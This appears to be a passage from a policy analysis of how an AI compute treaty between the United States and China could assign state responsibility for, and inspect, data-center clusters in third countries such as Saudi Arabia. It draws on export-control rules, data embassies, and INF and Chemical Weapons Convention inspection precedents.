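An operator runs the machines day to day. It can usually identify its direct customers, record their use and cut them off, which makes it a useful company for a government to regulate.

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much foreign compute governments could reach in this way. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded the nationality of each operator they could identify. Few projects disclosed their chips, so they used reported investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

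| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies evidently ran the expensive projects. If responsibility followed the operator, the United States would be responsible for almost ten times as much of this compute as China, though the figures probably understate China's share. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE was announced and Humain was founded. The study also counted cloud providers as operators, so it does not distinguish the company that runs a building from one that sells computing time inside it.

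Governments already obtain data stored abroad through the companies that control it. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress resolved the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. A compute treaty could similarly have each party order its operators to report large jobs, wherever the cluster is.

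The host's law might forbid some operators to disclose what the home state's law requires them to disclose. The host could also replace a foreign operator with a local one. An operator that rents out whole machines may know the customer's name but not what the customer is training.

### The user who controls the workload

A test based on who uses the cluster comes closest to the conduct that a treaty on dangerous models would be meant to control, because the user decides what the cluster does. It also gives the user's home state its own territorial claim. If engineers in Seattle direct a training run in Abu Dhabi, for example, they are giving the instructions from US territory.

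Cloud companies assumed that renting out compute is not an export. BIS took the same position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The November 2026 rule narrows that position considerably. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

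Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s, far too few for satellites to detect, so the rule depends on data centers checking whom they serve.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" sites, which share resources and balance their work as one system. A Chinese company that rented 500 H100s in each of 40 unconnected data centers would be below the threshold at every site. If a provider linked the sites, the company's 20,000 chips would be about 26 times the threshold.

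The rule also applies after delivery. If a data center later starts serving Chinese companies on this scale, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a license. Data centers that already served them have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face future export restrictions. American export law can treat this as a transfer even if the chips stay where they are, because it defines the term to include a change in an item's use or user within the same country.

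This may be the most vulnerable part of the rule. Senator McCormick's office quoted a statement that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign companies trained models on chips they accessed remotely. BIS could instead rely on its existing power over the chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier rentals contestable.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose products or videos for customers. The same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the landlord might not notice. A headquarters test also would not easily catch a new company in Singapore that worked for a Chinese developer but had no Chinese parent.

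### The origin of the chips

The November rule applies according to the user's nationality, but the United States claims jurisdiction through the chips. Under the American foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under American export law if its maker used American technology or equipment. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing. BIS also ruled out the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content, so a server assembled in Malaysia remains covered because of the chips inside it.

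Tencent's planned cluster in Indonesia, for example, would have 6,000 chips, each considerably more powerful than an H100. Even if each counted as only one H100, the cluster would be about eight times the threshold. The British supplier would probably need an American license to serve its Chinese customer there, even if no person or building involved were American.

Other governments have resisted such claims. In June 1982 the Reagan administration prohibited foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to fulfill their contracts, and Washington lifted the ban in November. Countries that want advanced AI chips are less able to resist today, because Chinese suppliers cannot yet replace Nvidia. BIS has warned that it may impose import restrictions or new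 license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their export status.

A chip's country of origin is a poor test of treaty responsibility. Under that test, the United States would be responsible for most of the world's AI compute, including chips that American companies sold years ago to buyers the government can no longer supervise. Chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make may fall entirely outside American control. It is also debatable whether a chip is American if Nvidia designs it in California and TSMC makes it in Taiwan on Dutch machines. Suppliers can more reasonably promise to sell only to buyers who accept certain conditions.

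### Models sold in Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is established or where the cluster is located. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed would reach that threshold in a little over two days.

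Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, so it has power over a developer without access to the developer's chips. But the act does not cap the size of clusters, and a developer can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not help a government worried about a rival's secret military model.

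### How existing treaties reach abroad

Several treaties already extend a party's duties beyond its borders. Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting of nuclear material. These apply to all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere", so a government could not escape inspection by building its enrichment plant in a neighboring country.

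The phrase would work less well for a private cluster. "Its control" means the state's control, and a state does not obviously control chips that one of its companies rents abroad. The cluster might still come under the state's "jurisdiction" through the company's nationality, but the parties could dispute that at length, as they did with Holy Loch.

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party must destroy the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, and any in a place "under its jurisdiction or control". Article VII requires it to extend its criminal law to its nationals acting anywhere, but only to natural persons, not companies. On this model, an American engineer who ran a banned training job from an office in Dubai would be committing a crime under American law, but the engineer's employer might not be. A compute treaty would have to name companies explicitly to cover them.

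The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers companies. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private firms. Their compromise was Article VI, which makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of non-governmental entities. A state must authorize private activities and supervise them continuously. This is the closest existing model for a promise about clusters that companies own and use. Its weakness is that it assigns supervision to "the appropriate State" without defining the term.

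Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that has registered a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. If two or more states were involved in the launch, the Registration Convention of 1975 requires them to agree on which one registers the object. Each registered satellite is therefore under one state's jurisdiction, even if its owner, builder and launch site are in different countries.

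Overlapping claims cause less trouble under the nuclear and chemical treaties than they would under a cap on compute. Two states that are both obliged to destroy the same chemical shell will at worst duplicate some paperwork, but if 50,000 chips count toward two national totals, each state loses 50,000 chips of its allowance. A treaty with numerical limits therefore needs something like the space registry.

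### Data embassies

A host can also agree not to use its powers over a data center. In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on a site in Luxembourg, commonly called a data embassy, for copies of the data the Estonian government needs to keep working if its servers at home fail. Monaco opened one there in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

*Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), a bill in Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés, reproduces the country's agreement with Estonia. No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonian consent, which is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Courts cannot seize the equipment, and the stored data have the status of Estonian state archives. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own sites. Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, but even then Luxembourg may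 hand the equipment only to an Estonian representative.

The two governments have described the site's legal status differently. Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Luxembourg told its parliament in a memorandum that the site is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it.

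The text of the data embassy agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg supports Luxembourg's jurisdiction. Estonia leases the premises, and Luxembourg's law fills any gaps in the agreement that international and EU law don't. Luxembourg gave up the power to enter the premises, but the land is still its territory. START I likewise treated American bases on foreign soil as the host's territory. A treaty that banned clusters abroad would therefore cover a data embassy unless the parties wrote an exception.

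A compute treaty that relied on the host state would be harder to enforce. Article 7 of the agreement prohibits uses of the premises that conflict with international law, so Luxembourg could object if Estonia used them to break a compute treaty binding on Estonia. But Luxembourg could not enter the premises to check. The two states would have to settle the matter by negotiation or take it to three arbitrators.

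Saudi Arabia has considered extending the idea to companies. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes a draft law, published for consultation on 14 April 2025, that would create three kinds of AI hub. Only a foreign government could operate a Private Hub, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law*, a vendor's commentary, says third parties could operate an Extended Hub under shared oversight. In a Virtual Hub, a Saudi-approved provider would host foreign AI systems, and the customer's home country would apply and enforce its own law.

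In May 2026, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still listed the draft as not enacted. If Saudi Arabia adopts it, the law would in effect apply the user test to Virtual Hubs. That could help a compute treaty if the customer's home state had joined and was willing to act, but if that state had not joined, the host would have given its authority to a government with no duty to use it.

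### A Gulf cluster with three home states

Consider a 50-megawatt cluster in Saudi Arabia with about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A Saudi company owns it, an American cloud company operates it, and a South Korean developer rents all of it. Part of this resembles real plans. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Amazon and Humain intend to offer up to 50 megawatts in a Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028. Suppose that only the United States and China have signed a compute treaty, and that the Korean developer starts a training run larger than the treaty allows.

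| Test | Responsible state | What its government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Saudi Arabia | Send in police or cut the power |
| Owner | Saudi Arabia | Order the owner to end the lease |
| Operator | United States | Order the operator to stop the job and produce its records |
| User | South Korea | Punish the developer and seize weights it has copied home |
| Origin of the chips | United States, if Nvidia designed them | Block further deliveries and penalize those who broke export rules |

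Under the territory, owner and user tests, no party to the treaty would be responsible for this run. The operator test would make the United States responsible, and the operator could probably stop the job within minutes of an order from Washington. Saudi Arabia might object to an American order that shut down a Saudi-owned site. It could prevent another by having a Saudi company take over the operation, which would leave Washington with control over only the chips.

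If the developer were Chinese, both parties would be connected to the run. Beijing could blame the American operator, and Washington could blame the Chinese developer. The American export rule would already require a license for this arrangement, but that rule protects American interests and would not determine which party had broken the treaty.

### Clusters at sea and in orbit

A firm could try to avoid having a host state by putting its cluster on a ship. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registers it. Shipowners can choose where to register, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register a large share of the world's merchant fleet for owners who live elsewhere. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but governments have never agreed on what that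 means. A floating data center could fly the flag of a state that had not joined an AI compute treaty and had little interest in what the data center was computing.

Moving a data center offshore leaves less of a gap in state jurisdiction than it seems. Within 12 nautical miles of the shore, a data center is in the coastal state's territorial waters, so Britain had jurisdiction over the 864 servers that Microsoft kept on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The coastal state also has exclusive jurisdiction over commercial platforms and similar structures up to 200 nautical miles out. Beyond that, a data center on a ship would still depend on fuel suppliers, ports and data carriers in some state's territory. A 50-megawatt ship that made its own electricity from liquefied natural gas would burn roughly 170 tons a day.

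Jurisdiction is clearer for a cluster in orbit than for one in the Gulf, because the state that registers a satellite has jurisdiction over it. If an American company launched a computing satellite from Florida for a Saudi buyer, the United States and Saudi Arabia would both count as launching states and would choose which of them registered it. Renting the satellite to a Korean developer would not affect the choice. Sales are harder to accommodate because only a launching state can register an object. If the Saudi owner sold the satellite to a Korean company, Korea could not take over the registration.

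Size is still an obstacle to putting clusters in orbit. The startup Starcloud put a single H100 into orbit in November 2025. A 50-megawatt cluster would need about 500 times the power that the International Space Station's solar panels produce.

A compute treaty could ban large clusters on ships and satellites, much as START I banned missile launchers on the seabed. Such a ban would be much easier to agree on before companies had invested heavily in offshore or orbital clusters.

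### Host first, home first or shared

A host-first rule puts responsibility on the government that can physically stop a violation. It also gives each cluster one responsible state, so no cluster is counted twice. But a treaty between the United States and China would then cover no clusters in the Gulf unless the Gulf states joined. Even if they did, the two largest AI powers could let their companies expand in smaller countries and leave those countries responsible for any violations.

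A home-first rule keeps responsibility with the states whose companies build the most advanced models. Those governments can fine the companies, prosecute their managers and exclude them from public contracts. But the rule must specify whether "home" means the user's state or the operator's. The user's state is the best choice for limits on training, because the user chooses the job. The operator's state is better placed to keep records and shut a job down.

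Shared responsibility would use both sets of powers. The Law of the Sea Convention has a version of it for deep-sea mining. A company that wants to explore the international seabed needs a sponsor, normally the state of its nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. In practice this second requirement has had little effect, because governments have tended to look at where a company is registered rather than who controls it. Nauru, for example, was the only sponsor of a Canadian company's subsidiary.

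With two responsible states, each may also wait for the other to act. The parties could reduce this risk by making the host answer for the number of chips in the building, the operator's home state for customer records, and the user's home state for the training run. They could also let a complaining state take its whole complaint to any one of the responsible states. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 has a similar rule for joint launches: a victim can claim full compensation from any one launching state, which can then recover a share from the others.

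To avoid double counting, the parties could list each large cluster once in a shared register and count its chips toward only one state's limit. Other states could still have duties concerning the cluster. The chips would count toward the limit of the first state in this order that had joined the treaty: the host state, the user's home state, the operator's home state and the owner's home state. The table compares this order with simpler rules, again assuming that only the United States and China have joined unless stated otherwise.

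| Cluster | Host only | User's home only | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi owner, American operator, Korean user, in Saudi Arabia | Nobody | Nobody | United States |
| The same cluster with a Chinese user | Nobody | China | China |
| The same cluster with a Korean user after Saudi Arabia joins | Saudi Arabia | Nobody | Saudi Arabia |
| American company using its own chips in the UAE | Nobody | United States | United States |
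| Chinese company renting chips in Texas | United States | China | United States |
| Saudi owner and operator, Korean user, in Saudi Arabia | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The fixed order closes most of the gaps but has drawbacks. In the first case, a Korean company's work would use up part of the United States' allowance, so the United States might tell its cloud companies to turn such customers away. Turning them away might suit the treaty's purpose, but it would also encourage Gulf states to run their own data centers, as in the last case.

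If a cluster's only connection to the parties is its chips, the parties would have to rely on controlling their supply. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. It bars parties from supplying nuclear material or specialized equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. Parties to a compute treaty could agree to sell chips only to buyers that accept registration. The rule would not cover chips already delivered, but their owners would have to accept registration when they eventually wanted newer ones.

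False or missing registrations need a rule too. The parties could presume that any party whose company appears as user, operator or owner is responsible until another party accepts the cluster. Without that presumption, a government could deny responsibility because the ownership records were unclear. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives the host a duty in a comparable situation, requiring a party that finds another state's chemical weapons on its territory to make the fullest efforts to have them removed within a year. A year would be far too long for a cluster that could finish a large training run in weeks.

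The parties would also have to decide how much a responsible state must achieve. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsoring state must take reasonable and appropriate measures to make its companies comply. A state that does so is not liable if a company still commits a violation. This is fair to governments, but a rival would care more about the model that was trained than about how good the law against it was. A compute treaty could excuse the government from blame and still require it to stop the training run, count the chips and deal with the model's weights. The government could seldom do all of this for a cluster abroad without the host state's help.

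## Inspection and enforcement on a host state's territory

The United States and China could sign a treaty that let each inspect the other's clusters in Saudi Arabia, but Saudi Arabia would not have to admit the inspectors. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 requires a third state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing, while Article 36 presumes that it accepts a right unless it indicates otherwise. Admitting inspectors is an obligation, so Saudi Arabia's silence would not count as consent.

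A host state also can't easily withdraw its consent. Under Article 37, the parties and the third state must all agree to cancel such an obligation, unless they had agreed otherwise. A cautious host would therefore want its consent to have an expiry date.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in the 1987 INF Treaty, four years before Washington refused to give Moscow a right to inspect American forces abroad under START I.

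### How INF inspectors entered host states

The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, many of them on allied territory. In *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Richter counts nine American missile bases and three support sites in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union had six bases in East Germany and one in Czechoslovakia. Article XI of the treaty (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*) gave each party the right to inspect in these "basing countries", although none of the seven was a party to it.

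The superpowers therefore made separate agreements with their allies. The U.S. agreement with the five Western hosts dates from 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty, and the U.S. Department of Defense reproduces it as *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*. The Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia signed theirs in Berlin on the same day, and East Germany's law gazette published it as *Abkommen zwischen der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik, der Union der Sozialistischen Sowjetrepubliken* (1989).

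The hosts also gave their consent directly to the inspecting side. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), the United States exchanged diplomatic notes with East Germany on 23 December 1987 and with Czechoslovakia on 5 January 1988, and the Soviet Union was exchanging identical notes with the five Western hosts.

The Western agreement bound the host states only to the duties it listed, and the United States remained "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for American sites on their territory. If Belgium had turned Soviet inspectors away, the Soviet Union would have had a complaint against the United States under the treaty.

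The table gives the main rules for a short-notice Soviet inspection of an American site in Western Europe.

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Names | The host had 15 days to object to a proposed inspector, and only because of a past crime or expulsion |
| Visas | The host issued them within 25 days, for at least 24 months |
| Notice | The Soviet side gave at least 16 hours' notice before landing, without naming the site |
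| Flight | The host approved the flight plan within 90 minutes |
| Choice of site | The Soviet team named the site 4 to 24 hours after landing |
| Travel | The team had to reach the site within nine hours |
| Escort | The United States supplied the escorts, and the host could nominate some of them |
| Immunity | Inspectors had diplomatic protection from arrest and prosecution |
| Visit | Up to ten inspectors could stay for 24 hours, or 32 if the escort agreed |
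| Quota | 20 inspections a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years, with at most half in any one host state |

These rules gave the host little chance to delay an inspection. If the team named its site as early as it could, it would reach the site at most 29 hours after giving notice. The United States had to tell the host which site the team had chosen, but could wait until an hour before the team left the airport.

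The hosts did get some protection. They could examine the inspectors' equipment together with the Americans and impound anything unrelated to the treaty. If an inspector broke the rules and the Soviet Union refused to remove him, the host could stop recognizing his immunity. The United States also promised to get the hosts' agreement before changing the inspection rules in ways that directly affected them.

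Inspections in Western Europe began on 4 July 1988 at two bases in West Germany. Later that month, 20 Soviet inspectors landed at Greenham Common to start counting American cruise missiles in Britain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Greenham Common was a missile base and Britain's entry point for inspectors. Another Soviet team visited Woensdrecht in the Netherlands, where the United States had declared no missiles, and an American team visited Hranice in Czechoslovakia, where the Soviet Union had removed its missiles that March. By the end of May 1991, the Americans had carried out more than 400 inspections under the treaty and the Soviets 230, including those on each other's territory.

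The hosts had good reasons to cooperate. The Western governments were getting rid of Soviet missiles aimed at them, and the Eastern ones could not refuse Moscow. Even so, Richter describes considerable burdens on the hosts, including new units in their armed forces and ministries. A Gulf state would have less to gain from inspections, because it wants its clusters to stay and grow. It would probably expect something in return for cooperating, such as a reliable supply of chips.

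The INF arrangements had two gaps that would matter for compute. Inspectors could visit only sites that the parties had declared, so a Soviet team that suspected a hidden missile at an undeclared Belgian base had no right to go there. The treaty also left out missiles that belonged to the host states. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles and promised to scrap them, but INF inspectors did not verify that it did. Under a similar compute treaty, Chinese inspectors might be allowed to enter an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi but not an Emirati company's identical one next door.

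### Chemical weapons sites on foreign soil

The Chemical Weapons Convention has standing rules for inspecting one state's facility on another state's territory. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the state whose facility is being inspected can be the "inspected State Party", which has the main duties during the inspection. The host state may send its own people to join the escort.

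If the host has not joined the convention, the state with the facility must take all necessary measures to get the inspectors in. If it fails, it must show that it tried. This obligation is weaker than the American promise under the INF Treaty, since a government could fail to persuade its host to admit the inspectors and still comply.

The rule concerns facilities that belong to a state. A German company's chemical plant in Texas is an American site for inspection purposes because it is on American territory. By the same logic, Saudi Arabia would be responsible for a private cluster on its territory, even if an American company ran it. A compute treaty would need an explicit provision to make the operator's home state arrange access.

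The convention also lets a government protect secrets during a challenge inspection, which another party can demand if it suspects a violation. The inspected side may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computer systems. Inspectors can still search for nerve gas with the computers logged off, but the same rule would obstruct a search for an illegal training run, because the computers are the evidence.

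### The same steps at a Gulf cluster

Suppose China wants to inspect the Saudi cluster from the previous section, which has 50,000 H100-equivalents, a Saudi owner, an American operator and a South Korean developer renting all of it. The United States answers for the cluster under the treaty. Saudi ministries and banks use ordinary servers in another hall of the same building.

Saudi Arabia would have to give written consent to both governments, as Belgium did for INF inspections. That would let inspectors enter the country. The United States controlled the buildings at an INF base and everything in them, but private companies control the doors, passwords and data at a data center. The Saudi government could make access for inspectors a condition of the owner's permit, and the operator could put a similar clause in its customer contracts. Both would be much easier to arrange before customers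 started using the data center.

Visas, flight clearance, escorts and immunity could work much as they did in 1988, but the inspection timetable would be too slow. At half speed, the cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows in a single run, in about 11 hours. A run of that size could start after China gave notice and finish before the inspectors arrived. Under the INF rules, the Americans had an hour after inspectors named a site to stop missiles and launchers from leaving it. The operator would need to freeze its records at least as quickly, and preferably always keep them in a form it could not alter.

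Inspection quotas would also need to be larger. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the cluster about 46 days, so inspectors would have to visit about eight times a year to come at least once during any such run. The INF limit of ten short-notice inspections a year in one host state would cover only one site.

Permanent monitoring would solve the problem of infrequent inspections. Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it. They could measure and scan large vehicles but never entered the plant. A similar team in Saudi Arabia could watch the power lines, data cables and deliveries from outside the data center. But the treaty allowed this kind of monitoring only at one plant in each superpower's own territory, so no host state had to accept resident inspectors.

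Votkinsk also shows that inspection equipment can cause disputes. In March 1989, Soviet officials stopped the Americans from scanning three railcars with a new X-ray system because the two sides had not fully agreed on how to use it. The dispute lasted nine days and reached the foreign ministers. At a Saudi data center, a similar dispute would probably be about software, and four or five organizations could object.

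### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors would have to count the chips and check their serial numbers. They would also need to check how the chips are connected, because 50,000 chips on one fast network can train a much larger model than the same number in isolated groups. They would need records of who used the chips, for how long and for what kind of work. They would not normally need to read the model's weights or the customer's data.

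INF inspectors had a simpler task than inspectors of AI compute would, because missiles are big. According to the inspection protocol on the Federation of American Scientists website, they could look inside only structures, containers and vehicles large enough to hold a treaty-limited missile, missile stage, launcher or piece of support equipment. This kept them out of desks, safes and small storerooms. A server with eight H100s is about the size of a large suitcase, so a size rule would keep inspectors out of very little of a data center.

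The protocol also barred inspectors from taking photographs themselves. If they wanted one, their escort took it with an instant camera that made two prints, one for each side. Neither side could easily alter a print afterward, whereas the operator of a data center could edit a log file before handing over a copy. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors could then ask the developer for its training records, repeat a small part of the run and check that the fingerprints match. They could do this on an isolated machine inside the building, so that the weights never left. This would work only if China trusted the chips, which an American company designed, to save accurate fingerprints.

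The table shows why access would take so much negotiation.

| Who | What they would want to hide | How they could block the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi government | Official data in the other hall | Refuse visas or flight clearance |
| Saudi owner | The building's security systems | Lock the doors |
| American operator | Its customer list and management software | Withhold records and passwords |
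| Korean developer | Weights, code and training methods | Withhold encryption keys |
| Saudi banks | Their customers' data | Ask a court to enforce confidentiality |
| US government | Weak points in American systems | Reject the inspectors' equipment |

The other hall is probably the easiest problem. Inspectors could confirm that it holds ordinary servers by looking at a few random racks and measuring the hall's power supply, without reading anything on the machines. The Korean developer is a harder problem because it holds the information the inspectors most need and its government has not joined the treaty. The operator could make cooperation a condition of the rental and switch off the developer's access if it refused.

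### Checks that do not need a visit

Some checks could work remotely, which would reduce the number of visits but not replace them.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. If signals travel at the speed of light in optical fiber, a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. A chip in Beijing would need at least about 66 milliseconds to reply to a server in Riyadh. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear close unless its key has been copied to a device near the server.

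The method is better at identifying which region a chip is in than which building. The area within 500 kilometers of Riyadh, for example, also includes Bahrain. The method would show that some of the 50,000 chips had gone to China, but not that the Korean developer was using the chips for a forbidden run.

Some ways of tracking chips have been tried in practice. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden trackers in certain shipments of servers that they thought might be diverted to China. In December 2025 it reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Customers would choose whether to install the software, which is useful to an owner worried about theft, but an owner who wanted to hide chips would leave it off.

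The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips before export. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. The requirement would not cover chips already in the Gulf unless their owners moved them or agreed to an update.

China may not accept a check that an American company runs. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and mentioned American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. Under a treaty, the American and Chinese governments could each run their own servers near the cluster and compare results, but they would still depend on the secret keys inside the chips.

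Governments could require cloud companies to find out who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. The proposal rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. The November 2026 export rule already gives data centers a reason to check their customers' identities.

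The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in the Senate in mid-November, would not cover the Korean developer, because it targets users from China and a few other countries. Identity checks also fail if the customer is a shell company with legitimate-looking papers. They work best alongside usage records, because a new firm with six employees and 20,000 chips is suspicious even if its papers are in order.

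Inspectors could check the operator's declarations by metering power at the substation. The cluster uses about 50 megawatts when it is busy. If the operator declared that 30,000 of the chips were switched off, the site should use roughly 20 megawatts. Metering would detect a grossly false declaration but not a slightly false one, and a site with its own gas turbines could bypass the meter unless inspectors also monitored the fuel supply.

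Power use can also hint at the kind of work the chips are doing. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use can swing by many megawatts within seconds. Inference is usually steadier because users' requests arrive at different times. But the swings from training can damage the electricity grid, so operators have started smoothing them with batteries or dummy calculations. A dishonest operator's power curve would therefore look much the same as an honest one's.

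**License conditions.** The United States could refuse to license chips unless the buyer agreed to inspections, meters and location checks. For the Emirati companies that no longer need licenses, it could make the same terms a condition of staying on the approved list. The terms would then be a commercial obligation instead of a diplomatic request, and a buyer that wanted more chips would have a clear reason to comply.

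However, the condition would bind the buyer and not the Saudi state, whose border officials could still turn inspectors away. China would also have to rely on Washington to enforce the terms against Washington's own customers. The parties could let China demand that deliveries stop if inspectors are turned away. American companies would dislike that, but without it the condition would protect China only when the US government chose to enforce it.

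### If the host refuses

Suppose the Korean developer starts a run of 10²⁶ operations and Saudi Arabia closes the site to inspectors. The chips are already installed and have no remote off switch. The table compares the available remedies.

| Remedy | During the 46-day run | Over several years |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new chips | No effect | The host loses its planned expansion |
| Stop spare parts | About 570 chips fail | Perhaps a quarter of the chips fail in three years |
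| Stop software updates | Almost no effect | Security flaws and trouble running new models |
| Withdraw foreign staff | Could stop the run | Local engineers probably take over |
| Charge the cluster to the home state | No direct effect | The home state has less compute to use elsewhere |

The figures for spare parts are rough. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days, or about 9 per 100 chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so fewer would need replacing. A shortage of spares would take years to shut down the cluster, and the training run would have finished long before then.

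Stopping new chips is a stronger threat than it looks in the table, because it can deter the host from refusing in the first place. Humain alone plans 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, so a 50-megawatt cluster is less than 3 percent of the capacity the country would put at risk. The threat weakens as the planned sites fill with chips. It also depends on every major supplier taking part, since a host that could buy good Chinese chips would have little to fear from an American embargo.

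Withholding software updates has a similar weakness, because programs already running on the cluster would keep running without them. Manufacturers could design chips to need a new electronic permit every month, so that the cluster would stop soon after the permits did. They would have to build this in before the sale, and buyers would worry that Washington might use it in an unrelated dispute. The Chinese reaction to the H20 suggests that others would share this worry.

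Withdrawing staff is the only remedy in the table that could work within days. Before leaving, the American operator's engineers could stop the job, cancel the developer's access and erase the keys to the management system. If they left without doing so, the run might continue. Local engineers could eventually reinstall the software and start again, and a host that expected trouble would train them in advance. The host might also stop the operator's engineers from leaving or from touching the machines, so the operator would do better to take these steps from its offices in the United States first and deal with any dispute over the staff afterwards.

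Counting the cluster against the home state would take 50,000 chips from the US allowance, whether or not those chips were doing anything forbidden. The chips themselves would be unaffected. This follows the INF principle that the United States stayed responsible for its sites in Europe, and it gives Washington a reason to choose reliable hosts. It would also partly compensate China. But the penalty would fall on the US government even if it had done everything it could, and Saudi Arabia could exploit that by threatening to refuse inspections whenever it wanted a favor from Washington.

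Charging the cluster against the American allowance also assumes that it is no more dangerous than any other 50,000 chips. If China believed that a dangerous model was being trained there, a smaller American allowance would hardly reassure it. Under general treaty law, if one party seriously breaches a bilateral treaty, the other may suspend or end it. China could argue that the United States had broken its promise of access and then lift its own limits, which would leave both sides worse off than the original violation did.

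The parties would have more control if they delivered the chips in stages. The United States could send 10,000 and send the next 10,000 only after Chinese inspectors had completed a successful inspection. If Saudi Arabia closed the site after the first delivery, the same run would take about 230 days instead of 46, and the two governments would have much longer to change its mind.
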